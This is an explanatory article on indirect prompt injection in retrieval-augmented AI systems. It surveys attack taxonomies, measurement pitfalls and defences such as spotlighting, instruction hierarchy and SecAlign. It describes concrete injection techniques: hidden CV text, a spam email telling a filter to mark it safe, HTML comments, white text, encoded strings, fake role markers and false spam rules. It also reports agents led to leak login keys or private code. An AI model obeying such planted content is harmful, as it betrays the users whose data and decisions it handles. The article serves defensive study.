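# Prompt Injection Through Retrieved Documents: Open Instructions, Hidden Instructions and Content That Shifts Reasoning

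## How planted text in a document reaches a language model

Indirect prompt injection manipulates an AI system through content that the system reads for a user. Assistants such as ChatGPT are built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. These assistants now search the web, open attachments and read a user's email before they answer. Whoever wrote the web page or email can therefore influence what the model tells the user or does with the user's files and accounts. Planted text reaches the model by this same route whether it contains an open instruction, a hidden instruction, or only content that changes how the model reasons.

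*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

### From a question to a sequence of tokens

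A language model's training data stops at some date and rarely includes a company's private files, so developers let the system look up information. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a financial assistant (NIST, 2025). In the system prompt, a standing instruction, the developer tells the model to be helpful and concise. A user asks for the net income of ACME, a company, in the first quarter of 2020. The system retrieves documents such as ACME's earnings announcement, and the model answers from them.

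The search runs on numbers. A separate program, the embedding model, turns any piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system computes a vector for every stored passage, and another for the question when it arrives. It then scores each passage *d* against the question *q*, most often by cosine similarity:

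$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0 with the same question. Real vectors are much longer, and the embedding model used most in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) produces 768 numbers per text. The system keeps only the *K* passages with the highest scores (five in that study).

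Next, ordinary software combines the pieces. OpenAI (2025) published the format that its gpt-oss models use. Each message begins with a special marker and a header that names a role, followed by a second marker, the content and a closing marker. The role can be system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. A web page that the model has asked for comes back as a tool message. The software joins the messages end to end and converts them into one list of tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as numbers. In the ACME case, the list would hold the system prompt, the question, the passages about ACME's results and the opening of the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Some developers skip the separate roles and paste untrusted content into the same prompt as their own instructions.

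### One stream and no barrier

OpenAI's format ranks conflicting instructions by source, from highest authority to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A retrieved document sits at the bottom. But the role markers are themselves tokens in the input, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. Nothing outside the model enforces them. According to the same guide, describing the desired output format in the prompt only influences the output, and a developer who needs to guarantee the format has to add code that constrains the model's generation. An instruction not to obey retrieved text would likewise seem to influence the model's behavior without guaranteeing it.

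Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, for example, a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the query separate from the user's input so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that no such fix is possible for language models, because they don't separate data from instructions and only predict the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection. NIST also traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C considers that comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect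 a similar fix, and his worry seems right.

Models' internal activity also provides evidence. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from this activity which role a piece of text belongs to. They wrapped identical web text in the tags of each of the five roles, so that the classifiers could learn only from the tags. When tested on a short conversation about gardening, however, the classifiers' scores depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on its tags. Text in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text.

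One conversation and one open model (gpt-oss-20b) would be weak evidence on their own, but the researchers report similar results on others. Stronger evidence comes from 1,000 attempts to make an agent, a model that can take actions, leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most. As the 2% rate suggests, a missing barrier does not mean that a model obeys every order it comes across. Developers also train models to ignore planted orders, with some success.

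### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the user. NIST uses "direct prompting attack" for any prompting attack in which the attacker is the system's primary user. One type is direct prompt injection, in which the user adds instructions after more trusted ones, such as the developer's system prompt, and tries to override the trusted instructions. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance to obtain an answer the model would normally refuse to give.

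People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. In his note *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he made the same objection to NIST's earlier taxonomy, which classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection. The taxonomy's 2025 edition defines the two separately but still discusses defences against jailbreaks under the heading of direct prompt injection. Jailbreaking targets the limits on what the model may produce, while direct injection targets the instructions of whoever built the application.

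In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who does not converse with the model. The attacker needs only what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change a document or web page that the system will read later. The victim is often the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of how planted text reaches a language model. Until then, they noted, researchers had assumed that the user was prompting the model. They pointed out that an application that retrieves text blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can attack remotely by placing prompts in sources the application is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. Planted text could change what an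 application did and control whether and how it called other software. Their list of possible harms included data theft, attacks that spread from one system to the next, and pollution of the information people rely on. The products are now old, but the analysis has held up well, and researchers still cite the paper for its definition of the attack.

Later definitions differ on planted content that contains no instruction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, describe indirect prompt injection as instructions in untrusted content that influence an agent beyond the content's authority. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also refers to malicious instructions, from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. (It drops the word "indirect", and its definition excludes a user who attacks a chatbot directly.) Neither definition covers a page that contains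 a false fact but no instruction. Yet OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away information, and a lot of phishing relies on a false story. NIST's account is wider and covers manipulating resources to affect how a system operates. The wider sense is more useful because a user who receives a manipulated answer is no better off if the source contained no instruction.

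### The system has to find the planted text

Planted text has no effect until the system fetches it. This happens automatically when the user points the assistant to a particular page or asks about the latest email. In a search over thousands of documents, however, the planted passage has to outscore the legitimate ones. Chang and colleagues object that earlier tests mostly skipped this step by putting the malicious text where the model was certain to receive it.

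They tested the retrieval step on 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they planted one text for each of 100 ordinary questions and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. A plain order to the model, unrelated to the subject of the question, never appeared in any collection. When they tailored the text to the question, it appeared nearly every time in most collections. On two harder collections the rate typically passed 80% and sometimes reached 90%, so the "near-100%" in their summary is slightly overstated. Larger and commercial embedding models offered no real protection. Across eight of them, the rate was 90% or more on a collection of financial questions.

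Collection size made no visible difference to these results, but competition from honest documents did. Chang and colleagues measured this competition as the similarity score of the fifth-best honest document. In MS MARCO, the largest collection, that score averaged 0.75 for the questions where the planted text got through and as much as 0.82 where it failed. A collection with many good answers to a question is harder to attack on that question than one with few.

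These figures come from texts that each targeted one question the researchers knew in advance. Texts tailored to one embedding model also often worked poorly with another, and in one pairing the rate fell to 10%. A real attacker would have to guess both the question and the embedding model. But people ask offices the same questions repeatedly, and one like "how do I claim travel expenses" isn't hard to guess. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email led a system running on GPT-4o to send out login keys in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well refuse. But a more careful main model does not change whether the planted email is retrieved, because that depends on the embedding model.

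It helps to keep the two halves apart:

$$P(\text{effect})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{effect}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

If the system retrieves a planted text for one question in five, and the text works half the time once the model has it, the attack succeeds for 10% of questions. A study that puts the text directly into the model's input skips retrieval and would report 50%. The retrieval rate probably also differs between kinds of content. A false statement about expense rules should start out closer to a user's question about expense claims than a bare instruction would, because it is on the same subject.

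### Counting successes and errors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the planted content has its intended effect, so it depends on how a study defines an attempt and an effect. In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, the planted text was meant to make the model answer "Yes" to every question. They counted a success only if the model answered "Yes" with the planted text in the collection and did not do so without it. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 20 of 100 questions without the planted text, and the planted text changes 48 of the other 80 answers to "Yes". By their definition, the rate is 48 out of 80, or 60%. Counting every "Yes" would give 68%, because it would include the 20 questions to which the model already answered "Yes".

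The number of tries matters even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how badly it can distort comparisons. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Success rates measured over different numbers of tries can't show which attack is better or which model is safer. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and a 98% chance in 392. One published comparison of two jailbreaking methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 sampled responses per request and the second had one. Both ways of counting are valid, because someone who sends out hundreds of emails cares about the chance that at least one works, while someone who opens a single web page cares about the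 chance per try.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether the attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, where attacks truly succeed half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs of each. The judge's mistakes can still produce measured success rates of 60% and 46%. This happens if, for the first system, the judge recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60), while for the second the corresponding shares are 76% and 16%.

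A detector is a program or model that checks text for signs of injection before or while the main model uses it. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. A detector that flags 20 of 1,000 harmless documents and misses 10 of 50 attacks has a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Most detectors give each text a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. With a lower threshold, a detector catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so judging it requires both rates.

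Attacks are rare in most collections of documents, so even a low false-positive rate can create a lot of review work. If the same detector scans 10,000 documents, 10 of which contain attacks, it flags 8 of those 10 and about 200 harmless documents. Reviewers then have to read about 208 documents to find the 8 attacks, and the other 2 still reach the model.

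## Three kinds of planted content and how to tell them apart

Before counting the attacks a detector missed, a reviewer has to decide which texts were attacks. This is easy when a web page contains an instruction to ignore the user, and much harder when the page only gives a wrong figure. The reviewer can sort most cases by asking whether the text contains an instruction for the model and, if it does, whether a person looking at the document can see and recognise it.

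Planted content can be sorted by whether it contains a request and whether the person would recognise that request. An open instruction is a request the person would recognise. A hidden instruction is one they would miss, because it is either concealed or disguised. A concealed instruction reaches the model, but the person doesn't see it, or sees only characters they can't read. A disguised instruction is fully readable but looks like a normal part of the document or the task. Text that contains no request can still cause a reasoning shift, a change in the model's conclusion, by supplying a false fact, a false criterion or a one-sided selection of true facts.

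### The mail filter

*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) gives the example of a mail filter in which a language model labels each incoming email as spam or safe. The developer's instruction sets this task. A spammer can't change that instruction and controls only the email.

The most direct option is a line in the email telling the filter to mark it as safe. Anyone who opened the email would see what the line was for, so it is an open instruction. The spammer could also put the same words in an HTML comment, a note in the source code that mail programs don't display, or print them in white on a white background. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) mentions white text as a way to make an order invisible to people. The model still receives the order, but it is now a concealed instruction. Or the spammer could create a disguised instruction by leaving the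 order visible but wording it as a routine handling note in the footer, between the legal notice and the unsubscribe link.

Liu and colleagues add an email that falsely announces that only emails with active links now count as spam. The email has no links itself and gives the filter no order. If the filter applies this rule, it still does the job its developer gave it, but it finds no links and lets the email through. Instead of a false criterion, the spammer could supply a false fact, such as that the recipient signed up for the mailing list, or could mention truthfully that the company has traded for ten years and leave out everything less flattering.

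Liu and colleagues define this kind of attack by three conditions. The explicit task instruction stays unchanged, no planted text directly commands a label or overrides the task, and the final label differs from the one the model gives without the planted text. The second condition does the most to distinguish this attack from other injections. Read literally, the first holds for every indirect injection, because an attacker who controls only the email can never edit the developer's instruction. The third describes success. Taken strictly, it excludes a false rule that the filter ignored, although the researchers count such failures when they compute success rates. It is better to leave the outcome out when sorting texts.

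They call the more familiar attack "goal hijacking" because it pulls the model away from its assigned task. Classifying attacks by whether the text contains a request gives slightly different categories. When planted text tells a filter to mark an email as safe and the filter obeys, the text clearly contains a request, but it is debatable whether the filter's goal has changed, because it still produces a label, which is what its developer wanted.

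### Hidden from people, plain to software

Whether a person can see a request is a poor guide to whether a program can detect it, so it can be misleading to rank open instructions as the easiest to catch, hidden ones as harder and reasoning shifts as the hardest. A detector that reads the email's full source code receives the HTML comment in ordinary words. White text is no harder, since only its formatting is different. The disguised footer note may well be more difficult for software, because a detector can read every word and still classify the note as a footer.

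Visible content can also escape detection. If the email displays an encoded string, the recipient can see something odd but can't read it. A small detector may not be able to read it either, while the much larger main model can. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe this gap but warn that encoding doesn't guarantee success, because a system can reject a suspicious string without understanding it. They also state that their categories don't universally rank attacks by how hard they are to detect. That difficulty depends on the application, what its defences can inspect and which checks they run.

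In one experiment that supports this, they had a language model rewrite 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a test suite in which an agent carries out office tasks. Each new version concerned the user's own task, was meant to change only the content of an answer or action, and took effect only under a stated condition. The text still reached the agent in the same way. None of the original attacks worked on GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, but seven of the rewritten ones (17.5%) did. The sample is small, and because the rewriting changed three properties at once, the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Still, the attacks became more effective without becoming any less visible to a human reader.

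### Three published classifications

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, describe each attack by nine properties, each with two possible values. Two of the properties affect whether a person would see and recognise a request. Presentation visibility is whether the person is shown the planted text. Instruction interpretability is whether they could understand it, once shown, without translating, decoding or piecing it together.

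The researchers judge visibility against a specified view of the document, including any assistive technology such as a screen reader, and interpretability against a stated reviewer. Without these reference points, "Can a person see it?" is too vague, because a web developer who opens the source code will see an HTML comment, and someone who reads Polish can read an order in Polish. For the mail filter, it seems reasonable to use the email as an ordinary mail program displays it, with an office worker who has no technical training as the reviewer. An HTML comment is then hidden but directly interpretable, while a displayed encoded string is visible but needs decoding. Both are concealed instructions, as is an encoded string inside a comment.

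The remaining combination, visible and directly interpretable, covers both open and disguised instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* gives two different tests here. In a summary table, the test is whether an average person could recognise the text as an injection, but in the full definition it is only whether a reviewer could understand the requested behaviour. A disguised instruction can pass the second test and fail the first. One real attack classified in the paper began with a public bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report looked legitimate, so a user asked an agent to deal with it, and the planted text led the agent to copy information from private projects into a public one. The researchers describe the instruction as disguised as part of a legitimate task, yet they label it visible and directly interpretable.

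In their scheme, the GitHub case differs from cruder attacks in another property, topic relation, which records whether the attack concerns the subject of the user's task. This is similar to disguise, but an on-topic attack can still be obvious to a human reader, as with the blunt order telling a mail filter to mark an email as safe.

A larger gap for this report is that the scheme classifies only injected instructions. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants a summary of a $500 invoice, and the planted text is an instruction to report the total as $50. An invoice that gave a false total of $50 would produce the same wrong summary, but it would fall outside the scheme because it contains no instruction. All 512 combinations of the scheme's nine properties describe instructions. The researchers' audit of nine benchmarks has the same limit, so it can't show how well anyone tests for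 planted content that contains no instruction.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present a classification called PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text. They hold the request fixed and ask what else the attacker could change to make the model comply. Their answer rests on a simplified picture of six decisions that a model makes about a piece of text, and each decision gives a class:

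- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for instance by declaring that it cancels earlier ones.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source, so that the text looks as if it came from the system.
- Obfuscation changes how legible the text is to anyone inspecting it.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority.
- Scenario framing changes the situation, for example by giving the model a new role.
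- Output coercion constrains the form of the answer.

A single attack can belong to several classes. The researchers classed 99% of 4,663 attack templates from existing benchmarks as instruction manipulation, so that label alone does little to distinguish one attack from another.

PIAtlas classifies putting an instruction in an HTML comment as delivery, which its scheme leaves out, and writing the instruction in invisible characters as obfuscation. It separates the two because a comment hides the text from people without altering the text the model receives, whereas invisible characters are themselves part of the model's input. This distinction is sensible for studying how models react. However, the recipient of the email sees nothing in either case, so Chang, Nikolić and colleagues label an attack with invisible characters as hidden.

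Damianakis and Psounis state that every injection gives an instruction. They report that none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class, as evidence that six are enough. But those schemes classify prompt injections and jailbreaks, and 709 of the categories concern something other than how the text is built. The check is decent evidence that the six classes cover ways of making a request, but it provides no evidence about text that doesn't make one.

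*AI Agent Traps*, from Google DeepMind (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks by their target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory and learning, or action; the interaction of many agents; or the human who oversees them. Content injection, the class aimed at perception, plants hidden commands by exploiting the difference between what software parses and what a person sees. Semantic manipulation, the class aimed at reasoning, corrupts the agent's conclusions "without issuing overt commands". These two classes look like concealed instructions and reasoning shifts under other names.

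The match is only approximate. Semantic manipulation also includes malicious instructions presented as education or as a security exercise, and those are still requests. False facts planted in a document collection go into a different class, the one for memory and learning. The false rule about links would therefore count as semantic manipulation if it arrived in the email, and as an attack on memory if the spammer got it into a company handbook that the filter consults. That distinction helps whoever is responsible for the handbook, since a planted rule there can affect every later email. But it puts the same mechanism in two classes, which is less useful for explaining how the filter reaches a wrong conclusion. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their classes can overlap, and a concealed order to leak data fits both content injection and behavioural control, the class for explicit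 commands aimed at the agent's actions.

Applied to the mail filter, the three schemes give roughly these labels:

| What the email contains | Kind of content | Chang, Nikolić and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Franklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible order to mark it as safe | Open instruction | Visible, directly interpretable | Instruction manipulation | Behavioural control |
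| The same order in an HTML comment | Concealed instruction | Hidden, directly interpretable | Instruction manipulation (the hiding is delivery) | Content injection |
| The same order as an encoded string on display | Concealed instruction | Visible, needs decoding | Obfuscation | No clear place |
| The same order as a routine footer note | Disguised instruction | Visible, directly interpretable | Instruction manipulation | Behavioural control |
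| A false rule about what counts as spam | Content that shifts reasoning | Outside the scheme | Outside, unless read as a request | Semantic manipulation |

### Hard cases

The same sentence can be an order in one task and data in another. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked to summarise the document should treat that sentence as text to summarise, but an agent told to do whatever the document asks should follow it. Similarly, if a company's security team warns staff about the latest spam and quotes its order to the mail filter word for word, the quoted order is not an instruction to the filter.

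*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a dataset for training detectors that tries to build this difference into its examples. Each prompt consists of a task followed by a short document in quotation marks, on an everyday subject such as an invoice or the weather. The added instruction, harmless or malicious, goes either inside the quoted document or after it, so that a detector can't learn to judge by position. The dataset also includes "hard negatives", harmless prompts on subjects that share vocabulary with attacks, such as a question about ignoring whitespace in a programming language. One labelling rule is cruder because it counts a request to reveal the system prompt as malicious wherever it appears, although a security manual might quote such a request innocently.

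Whether a text makes a request is a separate question from whether anyone authorised it. An email asking for details of a planned share sale makes the same request whether it comes from a colleague or a stranger, but only the colleague may be entitled to an answer. The person a text addresses is also an unreliable sign of whether it is an attack. Ordinary email is full of requests to its human recipient, and a filter should treat "please reply by Friday" as data. But in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could extract private data, the planted instructions also addressed the email's recipient and never mentioned an assistant. A better test is whether the text requests something the model could carry out, whoever it addresses.

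A request can also be phrased as a statement. As a rough test, a statement is probably a request if the model could make it true by obeying it. "This filter marks messages from this sender as safe" contains no command, but the filter can make it true by complying. Damianakis and Psounis call this indirect phrasing and treat it as an instruction. Nothing the filter does can make "This sender passed our security check" true. In PIAtlas, a false fact of that sort counts only as a reason to comply with some request.

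The test doesn't classify the rule about links neatly. A filter that adopts the rule helps make it true that only emails with links count as spam, and a small change of grammar turns the rule into an order to count only those emails. The rule differs from an order in how much it leaves to the filter. An order to mark the email as safe requires that label whatever the email contains, while the rule leads to it only if the filter checks for links and finds none. This is a difference of degree, and a false factual claim is a clearer example of content that contains no request.

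The full attack that Liu and colleagues tested is closer to an order than their example suggests. It adds a worked argument that checks the email against the false rules one by one and ends in the wrong label, so the filter only has to output the same label. The attack still meets their definition because no sentence orders the filter to give that label. With one model, the success rate on spam fell from 96% to 46% when they left the argument out. A false rule by itself is best treated as content that shifts reasoning, but a rule that comes with the finished answer is a borderline case, and its success rate shouldn't be taken as the rate for false rules in general.

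The last hard case is an honest article that happens to be one-sided, such as a product review in which every statement is true and nearly all are favourable. An enthusiastic customer might write it in good faith, and the manufacturer might publish the identical text after carefully leaving out the known faults. Only the manufacturer's copy is planted content, but a model can't tell the two apart from the text, and both give it the same reasons to recommend the product. The mail filter faces the same problem with the sentence "you are receiving this because you signed up", which honest newsletters use truthfully and spam copies.

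Franklin and colleagues concede that traps are often "indistinguishable from benign persuasive language". They want regulation to distinguish content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations from content that someone built to mislead it. That distinction makes sense in law, where investigators can examine the author's purpose, but a detector has only the text. If it flags the manufacturer's review, it must also flag the customer's, and whether each flag is a correct detection or a false positive depends on who posted the review.

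## Openly written instructions and models trained to ignore them

Open instructions are the easiest kind of planted content for a person to judge. If an email tells a mail filter to mark it as safe, a person can see that the filter should ignore the instruction without knowing why the author wrote it. The best current models ignore nearly all crude open instructions, but they still follow some that skilled attackers have refined.

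### Why models obey text in documents

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it on examples that pair an input containing an instruction with a good response. In nearly all of these examples, the good response follows the instruction, so the model develops a strong tendency to comply with requests. That tendency makes the model useful, but this training doesn't teach it to check who wrote the request.

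Training a model to disregard every instruction in a document would not work, because people ask agents to follow setup guides and deal with bug reports. In one real attack that Chang, Nikolić and colleagues classified, the user had asked Anthropic's model Claude to follow the setup steps in a PDF, and the attacker had disguised a harmful command as one of the steps.

The model is also poor at identifying where text comes from. Ye and colleagues found that it relies more on style than on role tags. In a passage that Willison quoted in June 2026, they predicted that defenders would have to keep blocking new injection attacks one at a time unless models become able to distinguish roles properly.

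### Commands to execute and commands to summarise

Poor perception of roles may be only part of the explanation. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can internally distinguish a command it should execute from one that is only material to work on. The researchers put short commands such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" into user messages that asked the model either to execute the request or to summarise the note. Half the versions had quotation marks around the command. Each layer of a model computes a vector for every token, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on the vector at the last token before the model responds.

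In the hardest test, quotation marks appeared with one role (instruction or data) during training and with the other during testing, so a classifier that relied on them would fail. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen instruction higher than a randomly chosen piece of data, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifiers reached 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, while one that used only surface features such as length and punctuation reached 0.51.

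This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, probably because the two studies measured different things. Ye and colleagues changed the tags around identical text. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the user's own words indicated what to do with the command. A model could interpret "summarise this note" correctly and still be poor at identifying whether a later sentence came from the user or from a web page.

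The researchers then tested whether changing this internal signal would change what the model does. At each layer they took the average vector for instructions and the average for data, and computed the direction from one to the other:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{instruction}}-\mu_{\text{data}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{instruction}}-\mu_{\text{data}}\rVert}$$

They paired a prompt that called for a calculator with one that called for a weather tool. If *h* is the calculator prompt's vector and *h*ᴰ the weather prompt's, they replaced *h* with

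$$h'=h+d\,d^{\top}(h^{D}-h)$$

This copies only the part of the weather prompt's vector that lies along *d*. At layers 8 to 16 of Qwen, it never changed the choice of tool in 100 pairs. At layers 18 to 22, it switched the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs, whereas copying everything except that part switched only 4% to 7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the role becomes readable some layers before changes along *d* have much effect on the model's choice. However, both prompts in each pair were genuine instructions, so the copied part apparently carried information about which tool to use, not just about roles.

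They also ran tests on AgentDojo, which is closer to a real attack. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal in one of four simulated settings (an office workspace, a bank, a travel service or the messaging program Slack). In 96 runs, Qwen achieved the attacker's goal 84% of the time. The researchers then reduced the part of its vectors along a direction they had learned by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones. This cut the rate to 31% when done just before the model acted and to 28% when done over the planted text, but made almost no difference at a random position.

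The direction that separated instructions from data was much less useful for stopping attacks. On a different set of 240 Slack runs, the attack success rate stayed near its initial 35% with that direction, but fell to 21% with a direction learned from Slack attacks.

These results fit the idea that a model can distinguish instructions from data and still obey instructions in the data. They don't prove that this happens in an ordinary hijacked run, because the researchers mostly read roles on one set of prompts and measured obedience on another. The researchers also caution that a model's sensitivity to an edit doesn't show how it makes the decision without one. The edits are also a fragile defence. A direction learned from one source of text, such as Slack, worked poorly on another, such as the agent's stored memory. On Llama, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 27% of the time with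 the edit and 26% without it.

### Marking untrusted text

The cheapest defences leave the model alone and change the prompt. Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, marks retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, used it in a public contest whose participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message the user had never requested. Their version worked in three steps:

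1. Software places the emails between delimiters, markers that include a random string. An attacker who can't guess the string can't fake the end of the email.
2. The software replaces the spaces in the emails with another random string, so that the marking runs through the whole text.
3. The prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.

If the string that replaces each space were a caret, "please reply by Friday" would become "please^reply^by^Friday". A large model can still read the marked text, and any instruction planted in the email carries the same marks. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a separate detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

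The third step is itself an instruction, which the model might not follow. Marking can also damage text that the agent needs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Defense Composer* that added markers could corrupt file identifiers, which an agent has to copy exactly into its next tool call.

One study tested 13 defences, alone and in combination, on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no defence, the agent completed 80% of its tasks when not under attack, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. Plain delimiters and a filter that restricted the agent's tools cut the attack success rate to 0.4%, while the agent still completed 77.5% of its tasks. Spotlighting combined with three other defences cut the rate to zero, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks. Because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack, a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the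 share of tasks completed.

The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with one another, for instance when one reworded text that another had to check. The attack success rate of zero also held only against fixed attacks. When they wrote attacks for each combination of defences, the success rate was 8% against both the four-part defence and the simpler pair.

### Training a model to rank instructions

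In 2024, OpenAI researchers described the instruction hierarchy, a method for training a model to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict. Trust follows the ranking in OpenAI's message format. Developers write training examples in which an instruction from a lower-ranked source contradicts one from a higher-ranked source. If a user asks for a summary of a page and the page contains an instruction to advertise a product, the target answer is the summary the model would have written without that instruction. In other examples, the two instructions are compatible and the target answer follows both, because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore its users.

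The LLMail-Inject contest, which ran from December 2024 to April 2025, gives some idea of what this training achieved at the time. Participants could get past Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft, with direct orders, but to get past GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained this way, they had to write emails that seemed to belong to the user's task. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the training made the difference, but it makes sense that attackers would turn to disguise once direct orders stop working. Attacks on GPT-4o mini also succeeded more often when the model had more text to read, which Abdelnabi and colleagues think may reflect a limit of this training.

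### Separate channels and preference training

Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and colleagues presented two further training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, at security conferences in 2025. StruQ, short for "structured queries", splits the model's input into an instruction slot and a data slot. Special tokens mark the slots, and a filter deletes any copies of these tokens from the data so that only the developer's software can open an instruction slot. The developer then trains the model on examples that have an instruction planted in the data slot and a target answer that responds only to the real instruction.

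The filter blocks a tactic that attackers do use. The top teams in LLMail-Inject often typed fake role markers into their emails to make the model treat what followed as a new message from the user. The organisers removed these markers from the input in the contest's second phase.

Let *x* be an input with an order planted in its data, *y*⁺ the answer to the real instruction and *y*⁻ the answer to the planted order. StruQ trains the model's parameters θ to minimise

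$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)$$

where π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to answer *y*. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely, but the wrong answer doesn't appear in it. SecAlign uses both answers. It applies direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

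Here π_ref is the model before this training, β is a positive constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, then with β = 1 the bracket becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.22.

The slots in StruQ are not fully separate channels, because the model still receives a single list of tokens. Neither method trains the model on planted content that contains no instruction, such as a false rule about what counts as spam.

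Meta SecAlign, a large open model trained to resist injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on earlier benchmarks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest, 32% succeeded. That rate was lower than for GPT-5 mini (47%) or GPT-4o (58%), but much higher than on the earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks relied on small sets of template attacks, whereas 839 people wrote the contest emails and adapted them to the defences. Many of the emails also resembled ordinary office messages, so the 32% partly measures resistance to disguised instructions.

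Newer OpenAI models were better at resisting new attacks. The researchers had a language model write 500 attacks in the style of those that had succeeded in the contest, and 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini but only 10 on GPT-5.2.

### How often current models obey planted orders

The largest public comparison comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, a security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the more robust.

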